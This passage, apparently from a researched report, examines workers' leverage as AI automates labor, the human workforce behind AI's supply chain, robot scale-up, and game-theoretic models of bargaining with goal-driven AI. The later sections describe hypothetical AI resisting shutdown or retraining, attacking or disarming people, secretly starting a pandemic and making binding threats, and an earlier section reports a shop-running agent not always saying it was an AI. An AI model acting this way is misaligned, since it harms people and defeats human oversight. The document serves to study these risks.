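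Neither study covered union contracts, which can also discourage investment, because an employer may hesitate to buy new machines if a strong union will claim much of the profit from them. Daniel Bradley, Incheol Kim and Xuan Tian compared US firms where unions narrowly won elections with firms where they narrowly lost, and reported in 2017 that a union victory reduced patenting by about 9 percent after three years. Patenting is a measure of invention, not of buying machines, so this result does not settle whether unions slow automation.

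Workers can also sell their consent to automation. In 1960 the union of West Coast dockworkers agreed to let employers mechanize in return for $29 million over five and a half years, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Containers then greatly reduced the number of workers needed to handle each ton of cargo. The deal gave workers money for leverage they were likely to lose anyway.

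### How much depends on policy

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank partly funded by unions, argues that policy matters far more than technology. It says US workers have lost bargaining power since 1979 because unions declined, Congress let inflation erode the minimum wage, and policymakers tolerated high unemployment. As evidence, Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, cite the late 1990s, when the internet was transforming business and productivity was growing quickly, yet most workers' wages rose because unemployment was low.

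Bivens and Zipperer also give an example of policymakers focusing on the technology. In the mid-2010s, employers used software that automatically rejected applicants who had been out of work for more than six months, and some people proposed banning it. Bivens and Zipperer argue that a ban would have helped one unemployed person at the expense of another, because there were too few jobs. More public or private spending would have created jobs for both. The Economic Policy Institute's *In the age of AI, new report explains how policymakers can empower workers* extends the argument to laws on AI at work and predicts that they will fall short unless workers also gain bargaining power.

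The disputes support much of this. The controllers lost partly because their strike was illegal, the dockworkers won partly because the president did not block their strike, and the Korean government restricted a kind of strike soon after a union gained from threatening one. But the historical evidence comes from economies in which employers still needed most workers. Low unemployment gives workers power because employers have trouble finding replacements, and it would give them much less power if machines could replace them.

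Once machines can do both tasks in the two-task economy, owners lose nothing when workers strike, so protecting the right to strike is not enough to give workers leverage. The law would also have to keep machines out, or let unions do so. The Roosevelt Institute, which also favors stronger bargaining rights, concedes that when a technology eliminates many jobs, worker power can reduce the harm but cannot always prevent it.

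### Bargaining one firm at a time

Even workers with plenty of leverage over their own employer may be unable to stop an industry from automating too much. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why, using a model where laid-off workers are also customers. Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI does the same work for $30, which saves the employer $70. The worker recovers 30 percent of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the unrecovered $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If there are seven equal firms, the one that automates loses only $5 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $30.

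Each firm therefore automates more than the owners would choose together. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative example, where each further task is harder to automate than the last, every firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although the owners' total profit would be highest at 35 percent. Everyone can foresee this, but a firm that holds back alone gives up its own savings and still loses sales when its rivals automate.

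Workers at one firm can demand severance pay, which makes automation less attractive there. But they have no reason to bargain over the $30 that rivals lose when the firm automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that severance narrows the gap between what firms do and what would be best for the owners as a group, but closes the gap only if severance replaces all the income the workers lose.

That result slightly understates how much severance can help, because paying it also lowers the amount of automation that is best for the owners. In the seven-firm example, if every firm had to pay about $32 for each $100 of wages it eliminated, automation would fall to the original target of 35 percent. But separate negotiations at seven firms are unlikely to produce that figure.

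An agreement among some of the firms does not solve the problem either. If four of the seven cooperated, they would automate 50 percent of their tasks and the other three would still automate 65 percent. Each member would also be tempted to cheat, since its rivals cannot easily see how much it has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task, $30 in this example, would fully correct the problem.

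The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and the problem shrinks if they do. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, sales would rise and firms would automate too little. The model is also about an industry's total profits, so it does not show how much automation would be best for consumers, who might gain a lot from cheaper products.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider workers who bargain with one firm and firms that bargain with each other, but not a union that bargains with a whole industry. The dockworkers' contract covers employers at ports from Maine to Texas, and union members can see whether a terminal has installed forbidden machines. An industry-wide contract like this could partly substitute for a tax, but only if it covers nearly all competitors. Shipping companies can send some cargo through Canada instead, and viewers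 can watch videos by people who have never signed a contract with the Writers Guild.

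## How far does AI production itself still depend on human workers?

The workers with the most direct leverage over AI's owners would be those who keep AI running. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that tests AI systems, guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, from quartz miners to chip technicians. Cotra and Lee debate in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and expand itself even if every human died. Cotra wants someone to trace the whole supply chain and count the people in it every year. Employment statistics are only a rough substitute because most miners and electricians also serve customers unconnected to AI.

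### Mines and chip factories

The International Labour Organization put worldwide mining employment at about 21 million in 2019. Large mines have automated much of the hauling. Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains at its iron-ore mines in Western Australia, supervised by staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away. People still blast rock and repair the machines. A truck driver can learn the job in months, but a mechanic's apprenticeship takes about four years. Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI stresses that such work is scattered. If machines can do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be in Chile for the rest.

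Chipmaking depends heavily on a few small mines. Two companies near Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of the world's purest quartz, which is used to make crucibles for melting silicon. Both stopped work when Hurricane Helene flooded the area in September 2024, but chip production continued because manufacturers had stocks and the mines began to reopen within weeks. Such stocks would also weaken a strike at the mines.

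Chip factories employ fewer people, but those people are harder to replace. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has more than 80,000 employees. ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on those chips, has about 44,000. Lee assumes that chipmakers have already automated most routine tasks and keep people mainly because machines break down and someone has to know their quirks.

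TSMC struggled to transfer this knowledge to its new plant in Arizona. It sent American recruits to Taiwan for up to 18 months of training. In 2023 it still postponed production by about a year, blaming a shortage of people who could install the equipment, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. The plant has produced chips in volume since late 2024, so the knowledge can be transferred, but it takes years. The Semiconductor Industry Association forecast in 2023 that the US industry would be short of about 67,000 workers by 2030.

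Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that chipmakers have a strong financial reason to train AI on what their specialists know, since they cannot expand fast enough to meet demand. A sufficiently capable AI could also read the manuals, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. But trial and error is slow in a chip plant, because an advanced chip takes about three months to make and an early mistake may not show up for weeks.

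### Electricity and data centers

A strike by power workers would affect AI much sooner than a strike at a mine, because a data center has only limited backup power. Only about 10,000 Americans direct the flow of electricity from control rooms, and roughly 125,000 install and repair power lines. Line workers serve an apprenticeship of three or four years, and their median pay was $92,560 in 2024. Software already forecasts demand and schedules power plants, and drones inspect lines, but people still climb the poles to make repairs after a storm. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that in rich countries 2.4 energy workers were close to retirement for every new worker under 25.

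Electricians are the scarce trade on data-center building sites, and an apprenticeship takes four or five years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 819,000 electricians in the United States in 2024 and expects 81,000 openings a year over the following decade, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. Their median pay was $62,350, about a quarter more than the median for all workers. The hiring company Skillit estimated in 2025 that construction workers earned about 30 percent more on data centers than on other projects. Employers have moved some of the wiring into factories, where workers assemble whole electrical rooms and ship them to the site, but electricians still have to connect and test them.

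Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centers is now 319,000 above the level implied by broader construction trends, up from 212,000 in its June estimate (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The figure covers all trades and measures a deviation from trend, not the total number of workers. Sen (2026) found in *The AI Buildout Is Now What’s Powering the Job Market* that four industries tied to data centers, utilities and related infrastructure account for essentially all net job growth in US construction and manufacturing.

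Most data center construction jobs end when the building is finished. Meta expects its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, to employ about 5,000 construction workers at the peak and about 500 people once it is running. Construction workers can therefore delay new data centers but cannot shut down finished ones.

The technicians who stay on replace failed chips, cables and cooling parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it reported 419 unexpected stoppages in 54 days and attributed about 78 percent of them to hardware. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and only three stoppages required substantial work by staff. Even if each hardware fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 2 percent of the chips. A walkout by the technicians who replace chips would therefore reduce computing capacity only gradually, whereas a broken transformer or cooling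 system could shut a building within minutes.

### Robot factories

Making robots takes relatively few people. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that producing 10 million humanoids a year, about 600 times the 2025 figure, would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to staff them. Most of these jobs need no advanced skills, so the staff could train during the year or so that construction takes.

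That figure leaves out the people who make the parts, which are the harder problem. A motor spins fast but with little force, so each major joint needs a reducer, a set of precision gears that trades speed for force. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. The world makes about 3 million of the planetary type a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids at six per robot, even if no other industry bought any. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. They work close to the companies that assemble the robots, which helps both improve their designs.

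### When AI does the planning and people do the handwork

AI may take over the design and management of all this work well before robots can do the work itself. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling about once a year. In the third, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

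Tenfold growth from AI-directed labor looks too optimistic. A bricklayer with good instructions still cannot lay ten times as many bricks, so most of the gain would have to come from better machinery, better-run factories and former office workers taking physical jobs. New machinery also needs power. In a model by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, even though AI can already operate robots.

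A period in which AI directs human workers could raise their pay while weakening their leverage. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, thinks an early investment boom might draw more people into factories, because investors would compete for construction workers and machinery. But if an AI knows how to fix a pump and can explain it through an earpiece, the worker no longer needs to know how. A job that once had 100 qualified candidates might then have 100,000. Manual skills such as overhead welding would protect workers for longer, since nobody can learn them from instructions alone.

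Lee thinks willing people with cameras and earpieces could keep an AI-run society going a decade or more before robots could, though he hopes they would refuse. Cotra asked whether as few as a thousand unskilled people, alongside millions of robots, would be enough. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because so much of the work is in places like crawl spaces and remote mines.

So far, AI systems have directed people only on a tiny scale. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, leased a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna used gig workers to fit out the shop and employees to run it because it has no body and robots are not good enough yet, according to the company's explanation quoted by blooloop. Luna interviewed applicants by phone and offered some a job after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes, according to The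 Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna did not always mention that it was an AI. Fortune (2026) reports that another Andon Labs agent recruited a barista for a café.

In August 2026 Luna, which managed the shop from day to day, recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but didn't apply it until Andon Labs told it to look the policy up. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs is the legal employer, guarantees the staff's pay, and still approves significant purchases.

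The staff had very little say. When two psychiatrists visited in June and tried to buy mugs, Luna, the AI, was offline, and the employee could not take their money because nobody had authorized the sale. A worker in that position is at least as dependent on the AI as it is on the worker.

On the website RentAHuman, AI agents can search for people by skill, location and price, and pay them when a task is done. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that the agent usually works for a company or developer. Many of the tasks may not come from agents. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks on the site and found that only 99 had arrived through software channels. The platform claims more than 776,000 sign-ups, and with so many people offering to do simple errands, no single worker can hold out for better terms.

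### How fast could robots replace these workers?

Humanoid robot production is growing quickly from a low base. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports more than 16,000 in the third quarter, so the year's total should pass 50,000.

Few of these robots replace workers in the AI supply chain. More than 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data. Only 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses, about 4,000 robots in total.

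From 50,000 robots a year, reaching a billion a year means multiplying output by 20,000. If output grows by a factor g every year, that takes

years = ln(20,000) ÷ ln(g)

But AI's owners would need far fewer than a billion robots a year to replace the workers who sustain AI. The last column below assumes that replacing them would take 20 million robots, one for each worker at the low end of Cotra's guess, and that each robot lasts three years.

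| Growth in yearly output | Years until a billion robots a year | Years until 20 million are in service |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 19 | 10 |
| Doubles | 14 | 8 |
| Triples | 9 | 5 |
| Tenfold | 4 | 3 |

The first row matches a market forecast in TechNode (2026) that shipments will rise from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 by 2030. That forecast is for ordinary commercial growth. Researchers who expect much faster growth usually assume that robots become good enough to do most manual work.

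Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025) gives the boldest estimate that comes with a calculation. It starts from car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. If the factories could convert half that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they would make nearly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. In a slower case without car factories, production starts at 10,000 a year, doubles annually and takes 17 years to reach a billion. Todd expects a robot to eventually cost less than $1 an hour to run, which he thinks creates a huge incentive to build them.

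Measuring factories' capacity by weight probably overstates how many robots they could make. Denain and Rivière discount one company's target to estimate that a robot factory can produce about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, compared with about 0.1 cars for a car factory. By that measure, converting every car factory in the world would yield roughly 80 million robots a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. A billion humanoids would also need about 2,000 times today's supply of planetary reducers. Todd acknowledged that some part might become the bottleneck, but he did not check which.

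Denain and Rivière, who examined the parts needed to build humanoid robots, consider a scenario in which demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots can do most manual work. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. The higher range would mean that output more than tripled every year from 2026. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and at least two years in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can be quicker.

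These estimates leave out robots that build other robots and assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion. Both could make the figures too low. Todd guesses that help from superintelligent AI would make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history. A commenter replying to *How quickly could robots scale up* on the forum LessWrong went further, guessing that a billion robots a year would be possible within about a year of superintelligence, but admitted to some hand-waving.

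These estimates also give little information about how long the robots would last, which Lee considers as important as how many there are. Producing ten million robots a year would keep 30 million in service if each lasted three years. If each wore out in a month, only about 830,000 would be working at any time, and someone would have to repair or recycle the rest.

### Could the last few human tasks hold everything up?

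Binder argues that production would not depend on human workers for long once robots could staff factories. Today a country gains little from building more factories than it has people to staff, so the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces. If robots staffed the factories, most of the output could go into building more factories and robots. Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast such an economy could grow, and found that its physical output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time.

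Suppose people still had to do one task in every 20. Everyone displaced from the other 19 could switch to it, so production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. Binder thinks engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then.

This is a good argument about growth if displaced workers can learn the missing task. A laid-off accountant in Ohio would need years to be much help tuning a chip machine in Taiwan, and until then the existing specialists could hold up production. Box carriers have no leverage because the accountant could learn their job almost immediately. Binder's calculation also starts once AI can do all cognitive work, and it assumes that such an AI could operate the machines needed for physical work too. Robots have trouble with delicate objects and long jobs, which is a reason to doubt that physical ability would quickly follow cognitive ability.

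Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years, and his median guess is 50 years. He has watched sidewalk delivery robots fail to spread widely even though they worked well six years earlier, more because of cost and repairs than any missing invention. He also expects companies to keep pairing specialized machines with a person who does the last 1 to 5 percent of the job.

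AI production will almost certainly need millions of people until at least the early 2030s. Denain and Rivière's plausible case requires robots to become far more capable by the end of 2027, and even then there would be too few in 2030 to replace tens of millions of workers. After that, the need for human workers could end within a few years or last for decades, depending mainly on how soon robots can do unfamiliar repairs and how long they last between repairs of their own.

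### Who is hard to replace, and where they work

Workers could gain bargaining power from AI production's dependence on them only if they were hard to replace and a work stoppage would do harm before the other side found a way around it.

| Workers | Typical training | Where they work | What a stoppage would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-plant and chip-machine specialists | Years | Mainly Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the US | Cut off new chips, while existing ones kept running |
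| Grid operators and line workers | Several years | Wherever data centers draw power | Threaten running data centers within hours or days |
| Electricians | 4–5 years | At each building site | Delay new data centers |
| Data-center technicians | Months to years | In each data center | Reduce capacity slowly, unless cooling or power failed |
| Robot assemblers | Up to a year | Mainly China | Delay new robots |

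Chip specialists and grid workers are in the strongest bargaining position. Electricians are scarce, but a developer can hire them away from housebuilders by paying more, so scarcity raises their wages more than their leverage. Robot assemblers and most construction laborers are easy to replace.

Many of the largest AI companies are based in the United States, but most of the chip specialists who could slow AI's growth everywhere live elsewhere. A TSMC engineer bargains with TSMC and votes in Taiwan. An American who has lost an office job to AI benefits from that engineer's leverage only if the engineer or Taiwan's government chooses to use it on other people's behalf. American grid workers are closer to the data centers and can vote on the laws that govern them, but the law can limit strikes that threaten the power supply.

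Robots come overwhelmingly from China. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) puts the country's share of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 at 77.9 percent. The earlier TechNode report puts it at more than 97 percent, probably because the two count different things. Chinese workers are not allowed to form unions outside the official federation, so the government is much better placed than they are to take advantage of China's dominance in robot supply.

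China refines most of the world's rare earths, the metals in the strong magnets that robot motors use, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licenses for several of them. Ford shut a Chicago plant for a week because it had run out of magnets, and Elon Musk said the controls had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot. The United States later lifted restrictions on selling chip-design software to China as part of a deal that restored supplies, but the workers who mined and refined the metals were not represented in the negotiations.

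## Could people bargain with AI systems that run production?

The workers, owners and governments that bargain over AI today are all human. If AI systems ran production for goals of their own, people could no longer count on the other side wanting human company or fearing human courts. No such economy exists, so the evidence consists of game theory and analogies. The most detailed analysis is Mohseni's November 2026 model of whether people could stay as well off as they were before AI even if the AI did not care about them. The model applies to any AI that acts as if it had goals different from people's, whether or not it is conscious.

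### What a bargain guarantees

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties split the gains from a deal. Each side can count on its disagreement point, and the agreement maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over those points. A later version adds a weight p, between 0 and 1, for the AI's bargaining power:

(people's gain)^(1 − p) × (AI's gain)^p

Suppose people and an AI can produce 100 units together. Without a deal, the AI would have 60 and people would have 10, so a deal creates 30 more to share. If bargaining power is equal, each side gets 15 of the 30, and people end up with 25. If the AI has nine-tenths of the bargaining power, people get 3 of the 30 and end up with 13.

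Both outcomes are better for people than no deal, but if people had 40 before the AI existed, both leave them worse off than they were then. Their disagreement point can be lower than their old standard of living because the AI may since have taken or bought the land and energy they lived on. A peaceful agreement that both sides accept can therefore still leave people poorer than if the AI had never existed.

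### How much the AI has to need people

In Mohseni's model, people and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Four quantities do most of the work.

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Independence (θ) | The fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people |
| Restoring share | The share of resources that makes people as well off as before AI |
| Sustaining share | The share that keeps human labor, institutions and infrastructure working |
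| Cost of conflict for the AI (γ) | The fraction of its full output that the AI would lose if bargaining failed |

Before AI, people had all the resources. If AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, people need only a fifth of what they had before to live equally well, so the restoring share is 20 percent.

An AI that does not care about people gives up resources only in return for their help. Suppose it could produce 100 units with people and 50 without them. Its output is proportional to the resources it keeps, so it gains from any deal that leaves it more than half of them. People need more than 20 percent, and any share between 20 and 50 percent makes both sides better off than they would be without each other. If the AI could produce 90 units alone, it would give up at most 10 percent, which is too little. In general, a deal that benefits both sides exists only if

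θ < 1 − (the restoring share or the sustaining share, whichever is larger)

If the restoring share is 20 percent and the sustaining share is smaller, exchange can protect people only while the AI could produce less than 80 percent of its output without them. The table uses Mohseni's formula for well-being, in which each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before.

| Output the AI could produce alone | Most it would give up for people's help | People's well-being at that share, compared with before AI |
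|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 154% |
| 50% | 50% | 145% |
| 80% | 20% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 62% |

People would accept the deal in the last row only if they expected to be even worse off without one.

Comparative advantage implies that people can add something to the AI's output, but they might add less than they need, so the 80 percent limit still applies. If human work raises output from 95 units to 100, the AI can profit from hiring people but will not give up 20 percent of all resources to do so.

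Greater capability doesn't change the limit either. If an AI that could produce 90 units alone and 100 with people becomes a thousand times as capable, it can produce 90,000 alone and 100,000 with people. People's help adds 10,000 units, but a 20 percent share would give them 20,000, so the AI would still do better alone. In this model, greater capability hurts people only if it brings other changes, such as robots that can repair power lines and so make the AI more independent.

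Greater capability could also help people. If resources in human hands became 50 times as productive, people would need only 2 percent of them. Exchange could then protect people until the AI could produce 98 percent of its output alone, as long as the share needed to sustain people was no larger than that 2 percent. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce the amounts they need only up to a point.

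### Why an AI that needs people may still pay them little

The 80 percent limit shows when a good deal is possible, but people may not get one. In the model, bargaining power includes advantages such as patience and speed of action. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will offer people only enough to keep them working or to match their disagreement point, whichever is higher.

Suppose an AI can produce nothing without human workers, and people need 20 percent of resources to live as well as before but would keep working for 5 percent. The AI could profitably pay them far more than 20 percent. But if it has nearly all the bargaining power, it pays about 5 percent, which leaves people with 35 percent of their former well-being. They accept because they would have even less without a deal. Plantation owners had the same kind of power over the enslaved workers they depended on.

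Mohseni also considers a hypothetical case in which the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together, with a restoring share of one third. A deal that preserves people's old standard of living remains possible until the AI could produce two-thirds of its output alone. But people fall below that standard when it could produce only about a third alone, because by then its bargaining power is too great. Across some 16,000 combinations of values, a deal that benefited both sides existed in 62 percent of cases, but bargaining produced one in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

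Competition among AI systems would help people. If several AI systems wanted to work with the same people, they would raise their offers until they reached the full value of human help, but no higher. For an AI that could produce half its output alone, that limit would be half of all resources. However, copies of one model might not bid against each other at all.

### When people undercut one another

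Mohseni's chokepoint result applies to whole countries as well as to individual workers. Suppose two countries each have enough technicians to maintain all the AI's chip factories. Each country had 40 units before AI and would have 20 without a deal. They undercut each other until both ask for 20, so the country that gets the work ends up no better off than it would be without a deal.

The countries still lose out if they differ slightly. If the second country would have 25 without a deal, it will not accept less, so the first can charge up to 25, well short of the 40 it had before.

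The result assumes that either country could do all the work. If the AI needed technicians from both countries at once, the countries could not undercut each other, and either could stop production by itself.

In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls something the AI depends on, such as computing. This group stays better off than before AI, without any goodwill from the AI, until the AI could produce 92 percent of its output alone. The rest of the population already needs a good deal of goodwill to be better off when the AI could produce only 50 percent alone. The groups differ because the example assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If the majority matched the small group on both, it would need no goodwill at the 50 percent level.

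### What people could threaten to destroy

People could also have leverage over an AI that hardly needs them if they could damage it. In the model this ability adds to the AI's dependence on them, so the condition for a deal that protects people becomes, roughly,

restoring share < (1 − θ) + γ

If the AI could produce 90 percent of its output alone but would lose 15 percent in a conflict, it would give up as much as 25 percent of resources to avoid one, which is enough to cover the 20 percent people need. If the AI didn't need human labor at all, people would have to be able to destroy more than 20 percent of its output to secure that share. Such an AI would be better off if people didn't exist, so it would always have a reason to disarm them.

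To give people bargaining power, the damage they threaten has to be large compared with what the AI can produce. The ability to wreck ten chip factories would be a serious threat to an AI that has 50 but only a nuisance to one that has 5,000. People would do better to threaten something all the factories rely on. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggest in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that people could prepare a system to cripple production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This might do people relatively little harm, since most ordinary computers use other kinds of chips. Salib and Goldstein also point out that an off switch that worked only some of the time would still make conflict risky for the AI.

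### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

A deal that is good for people today may not last if the AI becomes stronger. Suppose people get 40 units of output and the AI gets 60, and people can still halt its development. If they let it grow, total output will rise to 1,000. The AI could then give people 100 and keep 900, which would leave both better off. But once the AI is that strong, people may have no way to get more than 10. If they foresee this, they will halt development to keep their 40, and both sides will miss out on the larger gain.

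Scholars of war argue that a declining country may attack a rising one because the rising country cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger. They call this the commitment problem. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War* that commitment problems and mistakes about the other side's strength and intentions are especially likely between people and AI, because AI's capabilities are hard to measure and its workings are hard to interpret.

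An AI that cares somewhat about people can make the problem worse. In Mohseni's numerical example, people wastefully halt the AI in 65 percent of possible futures if it does not care about them, and in 86 percent if it cares a fair amount. The more caring AI gives them better terms while it is weak, so they have more to lose by letting it grow. The wasteful halts disappear only when the AI cares almost as much as possible.

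The other option is a promise the AI cannot break. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a commitment as binding oneself so that backing out is impossible or would leave one worse off. Such an arrangement is difficult to make because it has to hold an AI that may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. The terms also depend on who is stronger when the parties write them, so Mohseni recommends fixing lasting terms while people can still halt development. The ability to commit is also dangerous because an AI could use it to make binding threats.

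The model assumes that people can halt AI development with a single decision. In practice, rival companies and countries would each have to stop, and a government that halted its own AI might only give another country the lead. If people cannot halt development together, they have less to offer in return for a lasting promise, and they may have less time to obtain one than the model suggests.

### Legal rights as a basis for trade

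Salib and Goldstein want to use the law to make peaceful trade the AI's best option. Today an AI system is its developer's property. If its goals turn out to be partly wrong, the developer will want to shut it down or retrain it, and a capable AI would have a reason to resist. In their model, each side gets 1,000 points if both attack. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help much, because it already expects its owner to shut it down.

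Their solution is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. An AI short of computing power might, for example, offer people a vaccine formula in return for maintaining its servers. In the model, each trade earns each side 3 points. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 points it could have gained by attacking, so peace is better for both as long as each expects the other to keep it.

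That expectation is fragile, because a side that fears an attack still does best to attack first. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, before AI is dangerous. People could exploit a weak AI, so giving up that advantage to trade with it would show that they intend to cooperate. Like Mohseni, Salib and Goldstein want people to act while they are still stronger than AI.

There is evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But each of these groups could expect the other to remain worth trading with, whereas AI systems may not continue to find people worth trading with.

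The 1,667 trades outweigh the gain from attacking only if trade keeps its value. Suppose the AI needs people a little less each time, so each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before. Even an endless series of trades then adds up to only 3,000 points, and the AI does better by attacking. The same is true if the AI cares less about trades further in the future. Salib and Goldstein think this impatience would only increase the number of trades needed, but if it is strong enough, no number of trades would suffice.

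Mohseni similarly objects that rights to trade and own property protect people only while the AI gains more from trading with them than from taking what they have, and that the gains from trade disappear as the AI stops needing people. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would not restrain an AI that could win a conflict with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade, but they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. They rely partly on Noah Smith's argument that compute becomes too valuable to use on work people can do. Like him, they make an exception for an AI that is short of energy.

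An AI with property could also buy weapons, political influence or more computing power, and become strong enough to ignore the law. Salib and Goldstein would make its rights conditional on duties, which might include getting human approval before improving itself. The law could also forbid it to get better at the tasks people still do best, reserving that work for people so that the AI stays dependent on them. People would then lose whatever the AI could have achieved in those fields.

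They argue that the risk of making AI stronger is worth taking, because they expect a moderately powerful AI without rights to attack anyway. Someone who thinks developers could keep such an AI under control for years would find the bargain less attractive.

### Living on property instead of work

Legal rights might protect people even after their work has lost its value. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compared this situation to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have little to sell, so whether the locals respect property matters more than whether they value the retirees' skills or share their values. Hanson argued that people could likewise live on "retirement income" from what they own, even among far more capable robots. He thought people would be safest if the robots kept peace among themselves with the same law that protects people, because robbing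 people would then undermine rules the robots needed.

The Portuguese Inquisition, which Salib and Goldstein mention, offers some historical support for this. It seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practicing Judaism. Foreign traders became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant, because they could not recover a loan if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower. Robbing one group therefore damaged commerce for others, as Hanson would expect. But the seizures continued, and the king and the nobility could do little to stop them. AI systems might also find it easier than the Inquisition did to rob one group without alarming the rest, because they could easily tell humans from AI systems.

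Mohseni agrees that laws would protect people who had lost their leverage if those laws stayed in force, but asks who would enforce them. If another AI enforces them, people depend on whether that AI cares about them. If developers build respect for the law into the AI, they have in effect solved part of the problem of giving it the right goals. Hanson's proposal also protects only people who own something, unless owners or governments share with those who don't.

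### Would an AI that needs nobody leave people alone?

Matthew Barnett expects wages to fall below subsistence eventually, but he does not expect AI to attack people when that happens. In the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he argued that as people lose influence over the economy, harming them becomes easier for AI but also less useful. Hunter-gatherers today rarely interfere with anyone else's plans, so almost no one has a reason to attack them. More people would have a reason if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments.

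Barnett considered the objection that people might end up like wild animals, which suffer when someone clears a forest even though nobody wishes them harm. He gave three reasons to expect better. People can negotiate and keep agreements, which animals cannot. They might also enhance their abilities enough to keep up with AI. Finally, today's AI systems will be weaker than their successors, so they have an interest in a norm against harming the weak, much as young people have an interest in decent treatment of the old. He thought people could probably secure a comfortable retirement even if things went less than ideally.

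Steven Byrnes replied that most people follow norms because they care what others think of them, and that AI systems may not. He imagined an AI that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. Even if getting caught meant losing everything, the gamble would leave it with 20 percent more wealth on average. AI systems don't get sick, and a pandemic would hurt their economy much less if people no longer did important work. Byrnes also thought a negotiated peace could amount to repeated extortion, with people getting worse terms each time as they had less to offer.

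Mohseni partly agrees with Barnett. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything people have, people can keep their old standard of living even though the AI neither needs nor cares about them. But the AI could harm them unintentionally by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Hunter-gatherers are a worrying example, since many lost their land to farmers who simply wanted to grow food on it.

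Examples from biology are not much more reassuring about unequal partnerships. Mitochondria, which supply energy to cells, have lasted because their hosts still need them. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to perform one of their essential functions. Farm animals have also survived, but their owners control how they live.

### What the model does not prove

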